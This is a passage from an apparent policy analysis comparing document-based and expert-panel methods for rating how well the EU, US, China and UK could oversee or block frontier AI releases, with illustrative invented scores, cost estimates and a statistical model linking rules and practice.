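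China requires providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, so officials can withhold permission. These rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. Experts would have to judge whether reviewers look for catastrophic dangers or mainly for forbidden content. In Britain, no statute expressly lets ministers block a model's release, and experts would have to judge whether ministers could persuade a company to wait or could improvise with another law.

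The scores in this table are invented to illustrate how the methods could give different results. They range from 0 (could not stop a release) to 4 (almost certainly could).

| Jurisdiction | Invented document score | Invented expert score | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 4 | 2 | Clear powers, but new ones |
| United States | 1 | 3 | Little law, but the government has acted |
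| China | 4 | 3 | Permission needed, but perhaps for other dangers |
| UK | 0 | 1 | No power, but some influence |

The document scores in this table are too high for the EU and China but too low for the United States and Britain, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't fix them. The errors therefore don't all fit the usual complaint that documents make governments look better than they are.

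Pending laws could make the difference worse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If it passed, the American document score could jump from 1 to 4 while practice hardly changed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends letting California order an emergency shutdown, but this is not yet law, so a rating should not give it points.

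### Cost, speed, secrecy and the rest

| | Documents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Anyone can check the source, though readers may interpret it differently | A new panel would give somewhat different scores, and a model can estimate how different |
| Cost | Mostly staff time | The same staff, plus fees and recruitment |
| Speed | Days after a rule changes | Usually once a year |
| Secrecy | Misses whatever is unpublished | Catches some of it, if the people who know can talk |
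| Gaming | Governments can publish more | Governments can court or frighten experts |
| Legitimacy with governments | Officials can point to a missed law | Officials can dismiss a low score as opinion |

V-Dem is the best guide to cost. It spent more than $4.5 million between 2010 and 2016, not counting thousands of hours that universities paid for, according to Lindberg and Medzihorsky. The money paid for both methods, since about half of V-Dem's data are facts and half are expert judgments. Running it costs about $1 million a year, or about $11 per entry for roughly 450 indicators across 202 political units.

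An AI rating would have no such economy of scale. Four questions about ten jurisdictions make 40 entries a year. If two researchers and a part-time statistician cost $300,000 a year, which is a guess, each entry would cost $7,500. A panel of 12 experts who spent 15 minutes on each entry would work 120 hours, and at $100 an hour they would add $12,000, or 4%. A document-based rating would need most of the same staff, so cost is a weak reason to do without experts, although recruiting them would take more staff time than this estimate includes.

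Documents are better than expert ratings for tracking rapid changes. The Commerce Department imposed its restrictions on Anthropic in June and eased them within two weeks. A log of official actions could record both dates, while a single score for the United States in 2026 would not distinguish them. A small panel could also rescore a country within days of such an event, but the experts might overreact to the news.

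The people who know most about unpublished vetting are officials, developers' staff and contractors, and many of them have signed confidentiality agreements. If the rating requires every expert to write down reasons, these people will either leave out what they know or refuse to take part. One solution is to let experts mark a score as resting on confidential information and to publish the results with and without those scores, so that readers can see how much depends on evidence they can't check.

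Governments may accept expert scores of other countries more readily than one would expect. By 2020, according to Lindberg and Medzihorsky, the US development agency USAID used V-Dem indicators to help decide which countries were eligible for budget support, and the European Commission required its missions to use V-Dem data in annual risk assessments. A government is likely to be less receptive to a low score for itself, especially if the rating's funders live in a rival country. A panel with members from all four jurisdictions would help, as would letting governments correct factual errors, but not scores, before publication.

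### A combined design

The two methods could work together as follows:

1. Staff code facts from documents: which incidents a law covers, what powers it grants, how many requests for information an agency has sent, and when officials learned of known incidents. Two people code each fact separately, and bills and proposals earn nothing.
2. Staff mark a fact as "unknown", not "no", when there is evidence of an unpublished rule, as with the American vetting framework.
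3. Experts receive the facts but no scores based on them. They answer only the questions about practice, such as whether officials would learn of an incident in time, and write a sentence or two of reasons for each answer.
4. One statistical model takes in both the facts and the experts' answers.
5. The rating publishes a score for the rules, a score for practice, and the difference between them.

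V-Dem already combines coded facts with expert judgments in some of its indices. Publishing any gap between rules and practice as a result would be new.

### What the model would have to assume

The simplest model would treat the law as one more rater of practice. Suppose a country has strong practice but weak laws, which suggest a level of −1 on the latent scale. Five experts with a reliability of 1 perceive an average level of 1. If the law counts as a rater with the same reliability, the model's estimate is (5 − 1)/7, or 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The interval wouldn't show readers that the law and the experts conflict, just as it wouldn't show disagreement among experts.

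The problem gets worse if staff enter 12 clauses of one statute as 12 separate raters. The estimate falls to (5 − 12)/18, or −0.39, because the clauses outweigh the human ratings. The clauses, like repeated runs of one language model, are far from independent.

It would be better to give rules and practice separate latent variables and link them:

practice = α + λ × rules + gap

Here α is the level of practice in a country with average rules, λ is how much practice tends to improve when rules do, and the gap is the part of practice that the rules don't explain. Suppose α is 0, λ is 0.5 and gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8. For a country with rules at −1, the model predicts practice at −0.5. The five experts perceive practice at 1, and combining the two gives an estimate of 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The gap is 0.64 − (−0.5), or 1.14, so practice is clearly better than expected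 from the rules.

This model makes four assumptions that may be wrong.

The model assumes that λ is the same in every country. Rules may be a poor guide to practice where officials can act without clear legal authority, while in the EU an agency usually needs a legal basis for every order. A single λ would not describe either case accurately.

**The data can show what λ is.** With ten jurisdictions whose rules have a standard deviation of 1, and with perfect knowledge of practice, the 95% confidence interval for λ would be about 0.6 either side of the estimate. If the estimate were 0.5, the team couldn't rule out that rules and practice are unrelated. With four jurisdictions, the interval would be about 2 either side, which is useless. The team would have to choose λ and show how much the choice matters:

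| Assumed λ | Practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.52 |

The estimate of practice changes little, because the judgments of five good experts outweigh the assumption, but the gap doubles. So we can say with some confidence that practice in this country is better than its rules suggest, but not by how much.

**Using expert ratings means assuming that experts judge practice and don't infer it from the law.** An expert who has never spoken to anyone at the AI Office may read Article 92 and assume that officials test models. The answer then only repeats the law, and the gap between law and practice looks smaller than it is. Written reasons help because staff can set aside answers that cite only the statute.

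Zero means something different on each scale because each scale is centred on its own average. A gap of zero means that a country's practice is about what one would expect from its rules. If every government neglected its own laws equally, every gap could be zero.

### The case against asking experts

A sceptic could say that four jurisdictions and a few months of practice don't call for statistics, and that four well-researched essays would explain more than four numbers. Experts' scores may also reflect how worried they are about catastrophe, in which case an interval around the average makes their disagreement about risk look like a measurement of oversight.

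Much of this is right, but it weakens some questions more than others. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still judge whether officials saw a company's test results before a release. If a question uses words like "dangerous" or "in time", the answers do depend on each expert's view of the risk, so the question should describe a specific incident and deadline. For example, experts could estimate whether the responsible agency would have known about the OpenAI incident within three days of the intrusion.

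Essays can be hard to compare because each author chooses what to discuss. An essay on Britain might focus on its testing institute and one on the EU on its statute, leaving the reader unsure which government would hear about an incident sooner. Asking everyone the same question prevents this. A team could publish the individual answers and reasons first, and add a model only where it changes the result enough to matter. If the team can't find enough informed people to score China's practice, it should leave that entry blank.

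The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Even a wide interval implies that its width is known, but with so few cases the width would come largely from the team's assumptions. Publishing estimates of practice under several assumptions, as in the table above, is more honest than publishing a single interval, although most newspapers would still report one number.

### The case against relying on documents

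Scoring from documents lets a government earn points for written rules even if it learns nothing about the models its companies are building. 高 notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission that they had set up their single contact point for market surveillance. A scorer who read only the AI Act would have missed this.

Part of the reply is that documents include more than statutes. The figure for member states, for example, comes from a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Documents also record counts of information requests, dates of first notice and orders to delay a release.

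Rating the rules on paper also measures how hard an arrangement would be to undo, which experts rating current practice could easily miss. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to manage risks but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. A company can't drop that duty when it changes chief executive. The White House accord, by contrast, is only "morally binding", and a president can quickly revoke an executive order, as happened to Executive Order 14110. Two countries could have equally good practice in 2026 while only one had a law that made that practice likely to last until 2028.
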